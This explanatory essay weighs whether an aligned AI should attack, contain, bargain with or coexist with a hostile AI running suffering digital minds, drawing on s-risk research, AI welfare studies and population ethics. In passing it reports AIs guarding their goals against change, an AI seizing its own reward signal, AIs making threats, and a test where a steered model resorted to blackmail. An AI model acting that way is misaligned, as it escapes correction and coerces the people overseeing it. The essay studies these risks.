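# Should an aligned AI destroy a hostile system that produces extreme suffering, or coexist with it?

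## What exactly is the choice?

Whether to destroy a source of extreme suffering or coexist with it depends on how much suffering matters relative to everything else of value, and on what an agent is morally permitted to do to stop it. The question applies to AI because AI systems might one day cause more suffering than any human tyrant could, and another AI might be the only thing powerful enough to stop them.

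Suppose an AI system protects a civilisation of a trillion people across several star systems. They live long lives, most of which go well. A second AI system of about the same strength controls a neighbouring region. It runs vast numbers of digital minds, conscious beings that exist as software, and most of them are in agony most of the time. It has refused every request to stop. The first system could attack, and a successful attack would end the agony. But the attack might also kill the suffering minds, a large fraction of the trillion people, or, in the worst case, everyone on both sides.

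The protector in this case is an aligned agent, meaning an AI that reliably acts on good values, whatever the right account of those values is. AI researchers often use "aligned" in a weaker sense, for a system that does what its designers or users intend, but that is not enough here. In *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks*, an introduction to research on risks of suffering on a cosmic scale, DiGiovanni points out that an AI with the values of most humans might spread sentient life through space without doing much about the suffering in it. Progress in alignment could also give a malevolent ruler control of a powerful tool, he adds. The case therefore stipulates that the agent is good, though people who agree that it should be good can still disagree about what a good agent would do.

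The agent's rival is a hostile optimizer, a powerful system that pursues a goal opposed or indifferent to the agent's values and will resist any attempt to stop it. It need not hate anyone. The agent should not count on that goal changing, because an AI that evaluates plans by its current goals will generally try to make sure that later versions of itself keep them, as DiGiovanni explains. If the optimizer can also fend off interference, the resulting state of affairs may last a very long time. The agent probably cannot change the optimizer's goal, but it may still be able to change its behavior by changing its incentives.

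### Suffering, extreme suffering and s-risks

Vinding (2020), in *Suffering-Focused Ethics*, defines suffering as an overall bad state of consciousness at a given moment. This excludes an experience that contains some pain or sorrow but is agreeable on the whole. Leighton, in *Pragmatically reframing ethics*, adds that the subject must undergo the unpleasant experience involuntarily and wish to be rid of it. Someone who willingly endures a miserable hour on a mountain is therefore suffering by Vinding's definition but not by Leighton's. The minds in the example are suffering by both definitions, because they feel terrible and never chose to.

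The philosopher Jennifer Corns offers a third, broader account, which defines suffering as significantly disrupted agency. A captive whom the optimizer kept powerless but fully content might then count as suffering. Leighton rejects this definition because a person can calmly accept a lack of control, and because it leaves out unpleasantness, which Leighton considers essential to suffering. The dispute doesn't affect this case, since the minds are in agony, but it would matter a good deal if the optimizer offered to sedate them.

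Extreme suffering is harder to define, but usable thresholds exist. Leighton calls suffering extreme when it is unbearable, so bad that the subject would at that moment prefer to die, and places it at nine or above on a ten-point scale. Welfare Footprint's *Pain Intensity Categories*, a scheme for measuring animal welfare, runs from "annoying" through "hurtful" and "disabling" to "excruciating". People and animals do not normally tolerate excruciating pain even for a few seconds. They cannot attend to anything else, and they will risk their lives to make it stop. Severe burns are the standard example.

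Neither threshold is easy to apply to software. Leighton expects that estimates for non-biological minds would have to be calculated from a validated model of consciousness, which nobody has yet. DiGiovanni notes that it is philosophically controversial whether digital minds can suffer. The example assumes that they can and do, but a real agent would have to infer this from evidence and could be wrong.

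The minds' agony must also be very widespread for the case to involve what researchers call an s-risk. The usual definition, which DiGiovanni quotes, covers "risks of events that bring about suffering in cosmically significant amounts". Farmers killed about 70 billion land animals for meat in 2020, many of them after miserable lives. Even so, *A typology of s-risks* (Baumann, 2018) does not count animal farming as an s-risk, because the suffering would have to exceed all current suffering by several orders of magnitude. But an s-risk does not require that most lives go badly. Vinding imagines a future population of 10³² in which 99.999999 percent are extremely happy and the remaining 10²⁴ people, a trillion trillion, have lives full of extreme suffering.

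The careers organisation 80,000 Hours guesses that s-risks are very unlikely, much less likely than human extinction, but adds that it is hard to know because so few people study them. The moral question arises even if the probability is low, but it depends on the scale of the suffering, because almost nobody would consider risking a civilisation to end the suffering of a few victims by force.

### Goal, by-product or threat

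An optimizer might produce suffering for quite different reasons, and the reason affects what the agent can do about it.

Suffering may be a by-product of an efficient way of reaching some other goal, where the system responsible is either indifferent to the suffering or unwilling to give up efficiency to reduce it. Baumann calls such cases incidental. An optimizer that used sentient programs as labour would be an example. Suffering may also be the goal itself, as it is for a sadist. Or the optimizer may create suffering, or credibly prepare to, in order to make someone else give in. Baumann and DiGiovanni both class such threats with deliberate harm. For the present question it is better to separate them, because an AI that makes threats may place no value on suffering and need only an opponent who cares about it.

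One way to tell these cases apart is to ask whether the optimizer would accept a harmless substitute that served its purposes equally well and required no extra resources. If the suffering is a by-product, the optimizer has no reason to refuse, so the agent's problem is largely how many resources it would take to provide such a substitute. If suffering is the goal, no such substitute can exist, and the optimizer would want something else in return for any reduction. If the suffering is a threat, the answer depends on the agent's own conduct. The suffering is useful to the optimizer only as long as somebody might make concessions to prevent it, so an agent known to make concessions could end up causing more of it.

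Some cases don't fit the test neatly. In Yudkowsky's *The Baby-Eating Aliens* (2009), the opening of a science fiction story, human explorers meet a species whose adults eat nearly all of their own children. The children can talk, and they protest and scream as they die. The practice began as a way to limit the population when food was scarce. Advanced technology later allowed the aliens to alter themselves to prevent the surplus births, but they chose not to because the killing had become their idea of goodness (their word for "good" means "to eat children"). The adults love their children and do not seem to want pain for its own sake. But because they refused a painless alternative, in a negotiation their practice is much closer to a goal than to a by-product.

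The aliens also greet the humans with an offer to share everything, and their ship is an order of magnitude weaker than the human one. The aligned agent has neither advantage against the hostile optimizer. A single optimizer can have mixed motives. For instance, it could run suffering minds as labour and then threaten to treat them worse.

### Four options

The agent has more than two courses open to it:

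- Destruction: the agent ends the optimizer by force, at some cost in lives and in other things of value, up to the loss of everything on both sides.
- Coexistence: the agent leaves the optimizer in control of its own domain, with no agreed limit on the suffering there.
- Settlement: the two reach an agreement in which the optimizer produces less suffering in exchange for something it wants.
- Containment: the agent does not attack, but blocks the optimizer from expanding into new territory.

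The agony inside the optimizer's domain continues under both containment and coexistence, but containment limits the domain's future growth without anyone's consent. An optimizer that can expand will have more matter and energy next century, and presumably more minds in pain. Containment may well involve fighting at the border, but it is still not an attack, in roughly the way that Vinding's commitment to non-violence allows defence against aggressors.

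Of the four options, only settlement needs the optimizer's cooperation, so choosing it requires some reason to think the optimizer will keep the agreement.

Destruction is harder to reverse than the other options. An agent that contains its rival this year can still negotiate or attack next year if the balance of power holds, but an agent that has attacked cannot return to its earlier position. An attack may also fail, since the two systems are about equally strong. Failure would leave the suffering in place and add a war, perhaps with reprisals against the captive minds. Suppose that an attack has an even chance of success, and that a failed one would lead the optimizer to double the suffering. On average, the attack would then leave the amount of suffering unchanged, and the war would also cause deaths.

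### What an attack would hit

Apart from the risk of failure, the difficulty of the choice depends on who an attack would kill. Those killed could include the optimizer itself, the suffering minds inside its domain, members of the agent's own civilisation, and bystanders who belong to neither side.

If the agent could destroy the optimizer and free the captives without anyone else dying, the question would be easy. Vinding describes a passer-by who could, at no personal risk, relieve the suffering of someone being tortured in a house. Vinding thinks that walking on "would seem as ethically wrong as could be". It would also be wrong on most moral views, whether they start from suffering, rights or ordinary decency. Even if the optimizer is conscious and has some claim to go on existing, that claim is about as weak as such a claim can be, because the optimizer is doing the torturing and will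 not stop.

The attack is a rescue if the agent can halt the captives' programs and restart them somewhere better. If it can reach the optimizer only by erasing the captives, the attack kills the beings it is meant to help, and whether that is merciful depends partly on what they want. Knutsson and Vinding (2024), in *Introduction to suffering-focused ethics*, distinguish victims who actively reject their suffering, for example by judging it unbearable, from victims who cannot form a judgement because their minds are too simple or they are in too much distress. Some of the first group might ask for death and others might want the pain to end but still want to live, while the second group cannot tell the agent what they want.

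The agent exists to protect the trillion, who are not in pain and did nothing to cause the suffering in the hostile system. Killing a tenth of them to end that suffering would trade some people's lives for the relief of others, and moral theories disagree sharply about such a trade. Negative utilitarianism holds that the right act is the one that leaves the least suffering, so it counts their deaths against the attack only so far as those deaths involve or lead to suffering. On most other views, their deaths are a grave loss even if nobody feels anything. In the extreme version, the attack ends all the suffering by killing everything alive on both sides.

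### Value, right action and policy

People who argue about that extreme version are often answering different questions.

A theory of value ranks outcomes as better or worse. It can compare a lifeless region of space with one that contains a flourishing civilisation beside an enormous torture chamber, regardless of how either came about. Even someone who believes that nothing is good in itself, and that there are only bads to remove, need not rank destruction as the best outcome. As Knutsson and Vinding observe, such a person can also count being destroyed as bad for those destroyed, or the act of destroying as bad in its own right.

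A theory of right action tells an agent what it may, must or must not do. On some theories, the right act is always the one with the best outcome. Others include rights or prohibitions that rule out certain ways of achieving an outcome, so one could consistently think that the lifeless region would be better but that nobody may kill to bring it about. The choice then depends largely on whether doing harm is worse than allowing it. Vinding notes that few people would accept a hundred dollars if it meant a stranger would be tortured for an hour, though many would feel free to keep a hundred dollars that could have prevented such torture. The outcomes are practically the same, and Vinding attributes the different reactions largely to bias. If that is right, an agent that chooses coexistence is not excused by having only allowed the suffering. Otherwise, an agent that attacks would bear a responsibility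 for the people it kills that it would not bear for suffering it left alone.

A policy is a standing rule for a whole class of situations. An agent should judge it by all of its effects, including the mistakes the agent will make in applying it and how others will behave once they learn of it. DiGiovanni gives an example of how choosing a policy can differ from choosing the best single act. One group lobbies governments against space exploration to prevent suffering, another lobbies for it to build a great civilisation, and the two efforts cancel out. Each group may have acted sensibly given what the other was doing, but both would have done better under an agreement. Likewise, an attack might be right in one case even though a general readiness to attack was a mistake, because rivals would arm against it or the agent would sometimes misread the evidence. The people who build such an agent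 face the question of policy before any other, because they must decide how it will behave without knowing which rival it will meet.

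## How could a hostile optimizer come to produce suffering on a vast scale?

In *Suffering-focused AI safety*, Gloor (2016) sorts the ways an AI might come to produce vast suffering by how much control its makers had. The makers might get exactly the AI they wanted, but want the wrong things. They might try to give it good values and narrowly fail, which Gloor calls a "near miss". Or the AI might end up with goals nobody intended, and cause suffering through what it builds to pursue them.

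Baumann's later distinction between incidental and deliberate harm is more useful to an agent facing an optimizer that already exists, because the agent may never learn who built the optimizer or what they intended.

### Workers and simulations

An AI with no interest in sentient beings could still create them. Gloor argues that it would need large numbers of subordinate programs to do the work of engineers and scientists as it developed technology and expanded into space, and that some of these programs might be able to suffer. Evolution produced many sentient minds, which is weak evidence that some of the easiest ways to build a capable mind also make it able to suffer. Gloor admits that it is unclear whether such programs would perform best if they sometimes suffered. But if suffering improved their performance even slightly, an AI with no preference against suffering would accept it.

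DiGiovanni compares this to slavery, in which slaveholders mostly wanted labour and tolerated the suffering because they gave the victims no moral consideration. He adds that the risk depends largely on how hard it is to design digital workers that feel little or no pain. If it is very easy, an s-risk of this kind is unlikely by default, but an indifferent AI has little reason to make the effort if it is hard.

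A superintelligent AI might also run simulations detailed enough to contain sentient minds. It could simulate human societies to understand human psychology, or run evolution many times over to estimate how common aliens are and what they are likely to want. DiGiovanni points out that the detail that makes a simulation informative could also make its inhabitants sentient, and that removing their pain might make the results less accurate. For example, a simulation of evolution without hunger or predators would be a poor guide to what real aliens are like.

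These two routes make different assumptions about machine sentience. Worker programs would have to be sentient despite having whatever unfamiliar design the AI found efficient. Simulations would only require that a sufficiently faithful copy of an animal's or a person's mental processes also has experiences, which experts find easier to accept. *Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025) surveyed 67 researchers and forecasters, who judged brain simulations the most likely kind of computer system to be capable of experience. DiGiovanni also describes a route that requires no machine sentience, in which an AI that valued wild nature could seed planets with life and leave the animals to predation and disease.

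### Why a modest goal may be worse

None of these AIs values suffering, or even sentient beings, for its own sake. From this, Gloor concludes that an AI with a modest goal may produce far more suffering than one with an ambitious goal, and credits the underlying idea to Carl Shulman. A "paperclip maximizer", the stock example of an AI with an ambitious goal, tries to make as many paperclips as possible. Any matter it uses for simulations can't become paperclips, so it has a reason to limit its computing. A "paperclip protector" tries only to keep one particular paperclip safe. This takes almost no resources, so it can use everything else it controls to make the paperclip slightly safer, for instance by simulating possible attackers. If those computations involve suffering, the protector may produce far more of it than the maximizer.

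An AI that cares only about its own reward signal could behave in the same way. Once it has set the signal to its maximum, its only remaining task would be to protect the hardware, and it might colonise other galaxies to do so.

The argument depends on how much the protector values tiny reductions in risk. One satisfied with a one-in-a-trillion chance of losing its paperclip might leave most of its resources idle. Still, an aligned AI should not assume that a rival with a small goal is harmless. Such a rival would give up very little by switching to workers that cannot suffer, and Gloor suggests protectors may be easier to compromise with than maximizers.

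Even an AI that wants to create happiness could be reckless about suffering if it cares so much about filling space with happy minds that it doesn't slow down to prevent suffering along the way. Gloor guesses that such an AI could avoid most of this suffering by giving up perhaps no more than 15 percent of the happy simulations it would otherwise run. The figure is an illustration and does not come from a model.

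### War between expanding systems

If life is common enough in the universe, AIs spreading from different worlds will eventually meet. Gloor thinks they might reach a compromise but might also fight over resources, and some may be building civilisations of happy beings. Such a war could cause suffering even if machines are not sentient, because the victims could be biological. An aligned AI that attacked the optimizer would be fighting a war of this kind, so it could cause suffering too.

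Later s-risk research paid more attention to conflict. *An introduction to worst-case AI safety* treats conflict, including suffering created as a threat, as one of the field's two main concerns. The other is AIs that create suffering as a means to their goals. Intelligence alone may not prevent such conflicts. DiGiovanni explains that the well-studied reasons why rational humans go to war would also apply to rational AIs, even if a deal would have left every side better off.

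Gloor's 2016 proposals for safeguards included a simple backup goal that would take over if the main goal failed a safety check. In a later comment on the *Introduction*, Gloor called most of the proposals "inapplicable" and said that research on bargaining and threats looked more promising.

### Cruelty and punishment by design

An AI might also do exactly what cruel makers want. Gloor imagines religious fundamentalists who build one to punish sinners, and makers who give every living human a planet or galaxy with no rules about what happens there. A few sadistic owners could then cause suffering on a cosmic scale, even if nearly everyone else was kind. *The Moral Blind Spot in AI Governance* lists a more familiar danger, governments that use AI for surveillance, repression and punishment.

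DiGiovanni notes that sadism tends to occur with psychopathy, narcissism and a talent for manipulation, so people who want others to suffer may be unusually inclined to seek power and good at getting it. Few people want suffering for its own sake, but many throughout history have believed that wrongdoers deserve it, so a punitive AI seems more likely than a purely sadistic one. Such an AI might also arise without a punitive maker, because training could favour a tendency to harm others, or the AI could learn vengefulness from human writing.

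Anyone who wants to cause suffering will look for minds that can suffer, so this route assumes only that such minds are possible and that their makers can recognise them. A crude version of the method already exists. In *AI Wellbeing*, a 2026 project, the Center for AI Safety created inputs that raise measures of wellbeing in language models, and found that reversing the procedure lowers them. One resulting text describes being trapped forever in contradictory instructions and includes a plea for the reader to stop. The researchers say that today's models are not necessarily conscious, but they advise against pursuing such work without broad support from other researchers.

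### Near misses

In a near miss, the makers care about sentient beings and try to make the AI care about them too. Gloor's main example is an AI whose goal describes human-like beings and the conditions meant to be good for them. A programming mistake or an overlooked loophole makes those conditions miserable, and the AI tries to fill the universe with these beings.

DiGiovanni explains why a slightly wrong goal could be worse than a completely wrong one. Most possible goals have nothing to do with suffering, so an AI whose values are far from human ones will probably be indifferent to it. An AI that nearly shares human values already treats suffering as very important, and a small error could make it want more suffering instead of less. OpenAI had a low-stakes version of this problem when its researchers tried to train a language model to avoid outputs that people rated poorly, but a bug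 made the model maximize them. This shows that such reversals happen in practice, but a model that suddenly produces terrible outputs is easy to notice, while a subtly mistaken idea of happiness might pass many tests.

An AI with a faulty description of a good life might accept substitute creatures that fit the description but do not suffer, while an AI with a reversed preference would reject them. Either AI could cause suffering on a vast scale only if it could create beings that really suffer.

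Researchers disagree about whether work on alignment makes near misses more likely. A commenter on the *Introduction* argued that the worst failures would never arise if nobody tried to align AI. The author replied that completely misaligned AIs are dangerous too, because they may create suffering as a by-product or fight aligned ones. Since some people are already working on alignment, the author added, further work might make near misses either more or less common. The reply is persuasive, since stopping all alignment work is unrealistic.

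### Can machines suffer?

Most of these routes require digital minds that can suffer. The available evidence comes largely from language models, which may have little in common with the programs a hostile optimizer would run. Researchers have mainly looked for functional valence, meaning internal states that affect a system in the way pleasure and pain affect people, whether or not it feels anything. Williams (2026), in *Do bots feel bad?*, examined three studies from that year:

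- Researchers at Anthropic recorded the internal activity of Claude Sonnet 4.5 as it read stories about 171 emotions. The main dimension along which the emotions differed correlated at 0.81 with human ratings of how pleasant they are. Strengthening the pattern for "desperate" made the model more likely to resort to blackmail in a test.
- The Center for AI Safety team showed 56 models pairs of experiences, including conversations formatted as the model's own, and asked which had made them happier. The answers were fairly consistent, especially in larger models. Models with a way to end a conversation tended to use it more in the kinds of conversation they rated badly, though the strength of this effect varied widely.
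- A third team trained a small model to find rewarded squares in a maze and avoid penalised ones. The internal pattern linked to success or failure there also tracked success on unrelated maths problems. When the researchers pushed it towards failure, the model doubted its own answers and refused more requests.

Williams concludes that the evidence "fails to establish functional valence". The findings could instead reflect preferences, role-play or judgements about what is good. For example, a model might end a conversation because it has learned that the topic is inappropriate. The Anthropic study also found that the model used the same patterns for its own apparent emotions as for those of users and fictional characters. None of the studies tested whether a model would act to change its own internal state, the way a person with a headache takes a painkiller.

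*Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (2026) holds that functional welfare is "already here". It cites a "pain direction", a pattern of internal activity that researchers found in 25 models. The pattern responds to harm aimed at the model, including repeated rejection of its work. The paper would attribute such a state to a model only if several measures agreed and the state predicted behaviour in new settings. Even a state that met both conditions might not be conscious. *Beyond Behavioural Trade-Offs* (2026), which traced how information about pain and pleasure influences a model's choices, makes the same distinction and notes that learned associations between words could explain its results.

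Some sceptics think AI systems cannot suffer because they have no life that can go well or badly. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that these systems have preferences but no inherent drive, so nothing a user types can make them better or worse off. This argument is stronger for chatbots than for simulated animals, which would at least behave as if they had bodies to maintain and dangers to escape.

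Asking AI systems whether they are sentient does not settle much. *No Reliable Evidence of Self-Reported Sentience in Small Large Language Models* (2026) found that several models denied being sentient, and that tools for detecting untruthful answers gave no sign that they were lying. But a model can be sincerely wrong, and training can teach it what to answer. For *First-ever systematic, probabilistic benchmark of AI consciousness*, the research organisation Rethink Priorities asked experts whether humans, chickens, the 1960s chatbot ELIZA and the leading language models of 2024 had each of more than 200 features, then combined the answers under 13 views of consciousness. The result counted against the language models being conscious, but not decisively. AI Frontiers' *The Evidence for AI Consciousness, Today* argues that newer findings make the sceptical position harder to defend.

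Experts are more confident about the long run. The median respondent to Caviola and Saad's survey gave a 90 percent chance that digital minds are possible, a 20 percent chance that they will exist by 2030, and a 65 percent chance that they will exist by 2100. Of those who answered a question about digital minds' overall welfare ten years after the first one appears, 20 percent expected it to be negative. Caviola and Saad acknowledge that their survey probably overrepresents people who take digital minds seriously. But Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, found a similar pattern among 582 AI researchers and 825 American adults. Both groups thought it unlikely that AI systems have experiences now, but more likely than not that some will by the end of the century.

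### Acting on small and uncertain probabilities

S-risk researchers base their case largely on expected value, the size of an outcome multiplied by its probability, so they don't need to think that any of these routes is likely. A one-in-a-million chance of Vinding's 10²⁴ lives of extreme suffering gives an expected 10¹⁸ such lives, more than a hundred million times the number of people alive today. DiGiovanni adds that turning a worst-case future into an ordinary one would prevent far more suffering than removing all the suffering from an ordinary future.

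Few people work on the problem, which may make additional effort more valuable. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016) argued that discussions of the future tend to consider only extinction and utopia. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a textbook chapter, still covered s-risks in a short optional note.

Published estimates of the probability of s-risks disagree, and they are rough judgements about unprecedented events. Sotala and Gloor (2017), in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, consider s-risks comparable to extinction in probability and severity. DiGiovanni thinks the worst s-risks are much less likely than extinction, partly because most intelligent agents have no reason to want suffering and partly because there is no direct evidence of such events.

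Critics can therefore object that the probabilities are too poorly known to guide action. The chance of an s-risk may depend on facts that nobody can now foresee, so an attempt to lower it could just as easily raise it. DiGiovanni calls this the problem of cluelessness. One answer is to focus on conditions that would last for a very long time once established, such as the goals of the first AI powerful enough to prevent anyone from changing them. People would then need to predict only the events before that point. But they would still have to know which lasting conditions lead to more suffering, which DiGiovanni concedes may be very hard.

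The objection is a weaker reason to avoid research than to avoid war. Studying an improbable danger takes few resources, and the results may improve the estimates. If the agent attacked whenever a tiny probability multiplied by an enormous amount of suffering gave a large enough result, it could destroy a harmless neighbour. The same calculation could also count against attacking, since there is a tiny chance that the war would lead to even greater suffering. The agent needs evidence about this particular rival before it considers force.

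### What the agent must find out

The agent must first establish that the minds exist, and then that they suffer. Heavy computing would not prove that minds exist, since a paperclip maximizer's factories might contain none. Screams or pleas from inside the optimizer's domain would be weak evidence of suffering, because a program can produce them without feeling anything. Silence would not prove that the minds are content either, since the optimizer might have trained them to hide their pain.

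The agent also needs to estimate how much these minds suffer. A headcount could be badly misleading, because digital minds on fast hardware might experience years in a day and might feel more intensely than humans can. Most of Caviola and Saad's respondents doubted that minds with more than a thousand times a human's capacity for welfare would matter much within a decade of the first digital mind, but the agent may face its rival much later than that.

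Finally, the agent must ask whether the suffering will continue if it does nothing, which depends on how the suffering arose. A simulation might end once the optimizer has its answer, and worker programs might become unnecessary once construction is finished, but an optimizer whose goal is suffering itself would have no such reason to stop. These uncertainties compound. If the agent is 90 percent sure that the minds exist, 90 percent sure that they suffer if they exist, and 90 percent sure that any suffering will continue, it should be only about 73 percent sure that there is lasting suffering to end.

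## How much good can outweigh extreme suffering?

Even if the agent were certain that its rival's captives would go on suffering, it would still have to compare their agony with the good that an attack would destroy. The simplest way to state the comparison is as a weight on suffering, k, which is the number of units of good needed to offset one unit of suffering. "Good" can mean anything that makes an outcome better, though most of the philosophers below write about happiness.

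### From equal weight to none

Traditional utilitarians set k at 1. They add up everyone's happiness, subtract everyone's suffering, and think the right act is the one with the highest total. Ord (2013) is sympathetic to this approach in *Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian*. He thinks it explains why relieving suffering usually comes first in practice, since the same resources typically do more for someone in misery than for someone already happy.

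Other philosophers set k above 1 but finite, so enough good can still offset any amount of suffering. Ord calls this weak negative utilitarianism. Gustaf Arrhenius, Krister Bykvist and Jamie Mayerfeld have defended similar views.

On a lexical threshold view, good can offset mild suffering, but some suffering is so bad that no amount of good for others can offset it, so no finite k describes it. ("Lexical" refers to dictionary order, where a word's second letter affects its place only if the first letters match.) Vinding defends a view like this in *Suffering-Focused Ethics*. A stricter version drops the threshold, so that even a pinprick outweighs any amount of happiness, and happiness only breaks ties between outcomes with equal suffering.

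Under strong negative utilitarianism, good counts only where it helps to reduce suffering. The philosopher R. N. Smart coined the name "negative utilitarianism" in 1958 while criticising Karl Popper, who had written that "pain cannot be outweighed by pleasure" but was not a utilitarian of any kind.

Ord knows of no mainstream philosopher who has ever supported negative utilitarianism. Knutsson (2016) replies with a list of academics who have endorsed it or something close to it. They include the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad, who writes that "only pain matters morally", and the Swedish philosopher Ingemar Hedenius, who could not see how any amount of good could outweigh the worst evils. But several people on the list, including Hedenius, give some weight to good. The list is therefore weaker evidence that philosophers think happiness doesn't matter than that they think suffering matters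 more.

### Two options and one number

Suppose coexistence would lead to 100 units of good and 10 units of suffering, while destruction would lead to 20 units of good and 1 unit of suffering. If the value of an outcome is its good minus k times its suffering, coexistence is worth 100 − 10k and destruction is worth 20 − k. Destruction gives up 80 units of good to remove 9 units of suffering, so it is better when k is greater than 80/9, or about 8.9.

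| k | Value of coexistence | Value of destruction | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 19 | Coexistence |
| 3 | 70 | 17 | Coexistence |
| 9 | 10 | 11 | Destruction |
| 15 | −50 | 5 | Destruction |
| 25 | −150 | −5 | Destruction |

When k is 9, both outcomes have positive value, so an agent could prefer destruction without believing that a world with both civilisations is worse than nothing.

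The figure of 8.9 depends entirely on how much good and suffering the two outcomes contain. With a hundred times as much good in both, k would have to exceed about 890 before destruction was better. With ten times as much suffering in both, the critical value would fall to about 0.89, and a traditional utilitarian, who weighs good and suffering equally, would choose destruction too. Such an agent therefore chooses coexistence only while the suffering it could remove is smaller than the good it would lose, and that may eventually stop being true if the hostile optimizer keeps expanding.

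A strong negative utilitarian compares only the suffering in the two outcomes, 10 units against 1, and chooses destruction. So does someone with a lexical threshold view, provided that the suffering is above the threshold. Raising the good in the coexistence outcome from 100 units to a trillion trillion would not change either choice. But both people would choose coexistence if the attack itself would cause 11 units of equally bad suffering.

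### What is a unit?

This arithmetic is meaningless without a definition of a unit, and Ord doubts that anyone who sets k above 1 can provide one. Happiness and suffering have no obvious natural unit in common. If a unit is an amount of moral value, then one unit of good offsets one unit of suffering by definition, and k is always 1. The only other definition Ord considers is an amount of personal wellbeing.

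Vinding, in the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Point-by-point critique of Ord's "Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian"* (2022), suggests comparing happiness and suffering by felt intensity instead. Someone could then coherently hold that suffering is worse than equally intense happiness is good. Knutsson mentions the just noticeable difference, the smallest change in feeling that a person can detect. Benthamite, in a short video, proposes comparing the happiest and most miserable brains that a fixed number of particles could form. This comparison applies as easily to digital minds as to human ones, but nobody could carry out the measurement.

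Vinding and Knutsson both point out that traditional utilitarians have the same problem, because giving happiness and suffering "equal weight" also requires a common scale. The difficulty applies to any weighing of happiness against suffering, so it gives no special reason to prefer equal weight (k = 1).

Because k depends on the choice of unit, two agents can also disagree about k while agreeing about how much good outweighs a given amount of suffering. Suppose both think an hour of torture is as bad as a hundred hours of ordinary contentment are good. One thinks torture is a hundred times as intense as contentment and sets k at 1. The other thinks it is ten times as intense and sets k at 10. They will always make the same choice between torture and contentment.

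### An argument for a threshold

So far k has looked like a free choice. Mogensen (2022), in *The weight of suffering*, shows that a handful of plausible assumptions together lead to a lexical threshold view. Mogensen does not endorse the conclusion, and is mainly interested in what it costs to avoid it. The assumptions are these:

- Completeness: of any two populations, at least one is at least as good as the other.
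- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Separability: the ranking of two populations does not depend on people who exist and fare the same in both.
- The priority of agony: some number of tortured lives is worse than any number of lives that are only just not worth living. The philosopher Tim Mulgan's example is ten billion people who live long lives of unrelieved agony.
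- Outweighing: however many good lives one adds to a population, adding enough bad lives along with them makes the outcome worse, even if each of the bad lives is only slightly bad.

Suppose Mulgan's ten billion tortured lives are worse than any number of slightly bad ones. If a single tortured life were no worse than, say, a million slightly bad lives, then by separability and transitivity, two tortured lives would be no worse than two million slightly bad ones, three no worse than three million, and so on. Ten billion tortured lives would then be no worse than 10¹⁶ slightly bad ones, which contradicts the assumption. The same contradiction follows if we replace a million with any other number. So even one tortured life must be worse than any number of slightly bad lives.

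Next, suppose we add any number of wonderful lives to the world. Under the outweighing assumption, adding enough slightly bad lives along with them would make the world worse overall. One tortured life is worse than all of those slightly bad lives put together, so adding the wonderful lives with one tortured life instead would also make the world worse, no matter how many wonderful lives there are.

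Anyone who rejects this conclusion has to give up an assumption. Mogensen cannot take seriously the idea of giving up transitivity. Giving up separability means that the value of adding people may depend on lives that nobody can affect, such as those of the ancient Egyptians. Derek Parfit, who founded modern population ethics, objected to such views that research in Egyptology cannot be relevant to whether we should have children, and it doesn't seem relevant to whether the agent should attack either.

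Completeness is easier to reject, because two populations may be neither equally good nor one better than the other. But even without it, the rest of the argument still implies that some number of tortured lives outweighs any amount of good, and if we follow Mulgan, ten billion is enough. A hostile optimizer with a galaxy's resources could create more than that very quickly.

Someone who rejects the priority of agony will probably end up accepting the Reverse Repugnant Conclusion, that ten billion lives of pure agony would be better than some vast number of lives that are almost worth living. Traditional utilitarians already accept this. An agent that followed their view would leave ten billion captives in agony if freeing them led to a large enough population of mildly unhappy people.

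The remaining option is to reject the outweighing assumption and say that some lives are good enough to outweigh any number of slightly bad ones. Mogensen describes one such theory, lexical total utilitarianism, which gives each life two scores, one for what is deep and important, such as autonomy or meaning, and one for more trivial goods and bads. It ranks populations by their total deep score and uses the trivial total only to break ties. A slightly bad life has a deep score of zero, so no number of such lives can cancel out a deeply good one. Torture would presumably give a life a negative deep score, which enough deeply good lives could offset.

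Rejecting the assumption seems to me the most attractive option, but it has a significant drawback. Mogensen points out that most sentient beings on Earth are animals with short and simple lives, and that many of these lives may be slightly bad. If we reject the assumption, no number of such lives could outweigh the very best human lives.

Mogensen's conclusion is about adding lives to a population, so it applies most directly to captives the optimizer has yet to create. Captives who are already in agony have tortured lives whether or not the agent attacks. The conclusion also ranks outcomes but doesn't establish what anyone should do, although Mogensen thinks its greatest drawback is that it appears to make human extinction desirable.

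Some people accept a lexical threshold on more direct grounds. In Ursula K. Le Guin's story "The Ones Who Walk Away from Omelas", the happiness of a whole city depends on the misery of one child in a locked room, and many readers sympathise with the citizens who leave. Mogensen thinks these readers are reacting to the wrong done to the child, and need not believe that the city's happiness is too small to outweigh the misery. To test this, Mogensen imagines that the child is in a distant country and that the misery does nothing for the city, but that a rescue would still destroy the city's happiness. Mogensen then no longer has the intuition that the suffering must end however much happiness is lost, though Mayerfeld does have that intuition about a similar case.

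The revised story is close to the agent's situation, since the trillion people the agent protects gain nothing from the captives' agony. But the story has only one victim. Someone who would leave one child in misery to save a city has rejected the lexical threshold view, at least for misery that severe, and could still have a k high enough to favour destruction when there are trillions of victims.

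### From scalding water to a mild nuisance

The best-known objection to thresholds is the sequence argument. The post *Against negative utilitarianism* illustrates it with boiling water. Being scalded is terrible, but if the water is a fraction of a degree cooler, the pain is only slightly less bad. After enough small steps, the water is merely a bit too warm.

Suppose that at each step, ten people suffering the slightly milder pain is at least as bad as one person suffering the slightly worse pain. After a thousand steps, one scalding is no worse than 10¹⁰⁰⁰ mild nuisances, which is an enormous but finite number. If some amount of happiness can offset one nuisance, a finite amount can offset them all, and therefore the scalding. Ord argues similarly from a million people in agony down to a single pinprick, and then from one happy year up to enough happiness to outweigh the agony.

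Ord thinks that anyone who still defends the threshold must say that a barely detectable increase in pain can make it infinitely worse, that one extra pinprick can do so, or that the value happiness can add is limited.

Knutsson replies that one can say some suffering is worse than any number of milder pains without saying it is "infinitely worse". This is correct but doesn't help much, because it would be nearly as strange if no number of people in water at 70 degrees could be as badly off, in total, as one person in water at 70.1.

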